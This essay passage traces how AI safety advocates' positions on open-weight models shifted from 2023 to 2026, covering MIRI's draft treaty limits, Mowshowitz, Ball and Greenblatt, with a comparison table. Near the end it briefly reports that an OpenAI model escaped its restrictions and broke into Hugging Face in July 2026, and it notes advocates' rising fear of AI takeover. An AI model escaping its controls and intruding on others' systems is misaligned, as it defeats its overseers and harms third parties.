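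MIRI's demands grew. Its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) focused on ensuring that a model was safe before publication. By August 2025, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher was arguing for a treaty that would ban large training runs and restrict research, which he summarizes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). A full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), followed in November.

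A related draft treaty, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, sets very low limits on training. Article IV would let developers freely train models with fewer than 10^22 operations. Larger runs would come under an international agency, and runs above 10^24 would need a special exemption. The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier would reach 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used nearly six times that many to train Kimi K2.5. Article VIII would also restrict research into training methods that spread the work over many sites or run on consumer hardware, which are the methods small open-source groups need most.

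Such a treaty would end both open and closed releases at the frontier, because nobody would be training new frontier models. Alexander described plans of this kind as incompatible with open weights. Their supporters presented this as collateral damage, and he urged advocates to admit the damage honestly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, advised governments against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand.

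Mowshowitz held firm on weights in particular. In July 2026 he repeated the slogan "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This" as a section heading. His estimates for Kimi K3 were more moderate, with a 10% chance that people would regret its release and about a 2% chance that the release would prove a rather serious mistake. He admitted that open models become dangerous at a higher level of ability than he had expected. He also opposed a US ban on Chinese models, which he thought would send business elsewhere and achieve nothing. He suggested preserving the research benefits by letting researchers examine dangerous models without putting the weights online.

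Like Alexander, he expected smaller disasters to come before a loss of control, but he drew a different lesson. He doubted that governments would act in earnest until a catastrophe happened or people got badly hurt. They might then watch everyone who could run a model, leaving people less free than if the developer had never published it.

### Why the demands changed

The table compares what several participants wanted at different times. The only supporter of open weights in it is Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI policy and now works at OpenAI.

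| Who | Earlier position | Position in 2025 or 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm (2024) | Publish and follow a safety framework | Narrower |
| Amodei | Tests before release, with extra duties for large published models (2023) | Tests for all capable models | Little |
| Alexander | Objected to making advanced AI open (2015) | Neutral | Softer |
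| Mowshowitz | Sensible rules would make publishing high-concern models illegal (2024) | Frontier open weights are unsafe, but Chinese models should not face a ban | Same principle, higher danger level |
| MIRI | Publish only with confidence that no significant harm will follow (2024) | Stop all large training runs | Much broader |
| Ball | Open weights are good until models become too dangerous (2024) | That point is approaching | Closer to the advocates |

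One explanation is that most of the demands were always conditional. Seger and colleagues wrote in a footnote in 2023 that they did not claim existing models were too risky, and Amodei was saying much the same. This explains why so few advocates objected to particular releases in 2024, but not how they responded in 2026. Advocates should press a conditional demand harder once its condition is met, and open models can now break into software at a level that the UK's AI Security Institute considers a lasting misuse risk. Ball did change his position as the facts changed, but most advocates asked for tests or made no specific demand.

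Weak early evidence likewise explains only part of the narrowing. The controlled studies of January 2024 would have made any careful advocate more cautious, but demands concerning weights stayed modest even as the evidence of danger grew stronger in 2025 and 2026.

Chinese releases made an American rule less useful, and Amodei made a similar argument when he opposed a ban on Chinese models. Greenblatt did not make this argument, although it strengthens his advice. His figure of 100,000 deaths compares publication with a world in which nobody publishes. If Moonshot or DeepSeek would publish an equally capable model a few months later, a successful campaign against an American company would prevent only a small part of those deaths.

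The research value of open models persuaded some people in the movement. In the forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, one writer called open source very valuable for AI safety work but feared that attackers would gain far more from it than defenders in the long run. If researchers mostly use small models, however, this research value is a reason to exempt small models from restrictions, but not the frontier models that advocates wanted to withhold.

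Lost political fights are the explanation for the narrower demands with the most direct support, because Greenblatt and Alexander both gave political drawbacks as a reason not to campaign. They wrote for themselves, and most of the organisations that went quiet have not explained why. But developers had already strongly resisted SB 1047, even though the bill did not mention open weights, and 235 companies signed the 2026 letter within about ten days.

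Fights over open weights looked less worthwhile to safety advocates because they increasingly feared an AI takeover more than misuse. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. The model was closed, so a rule about published weights would not have prevented the break-in. Four days after the industry letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Jack Clark, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. For someone who mainly fears that companies will lose control of their own systems, that request deserves more political effort than restricting who may download weights.
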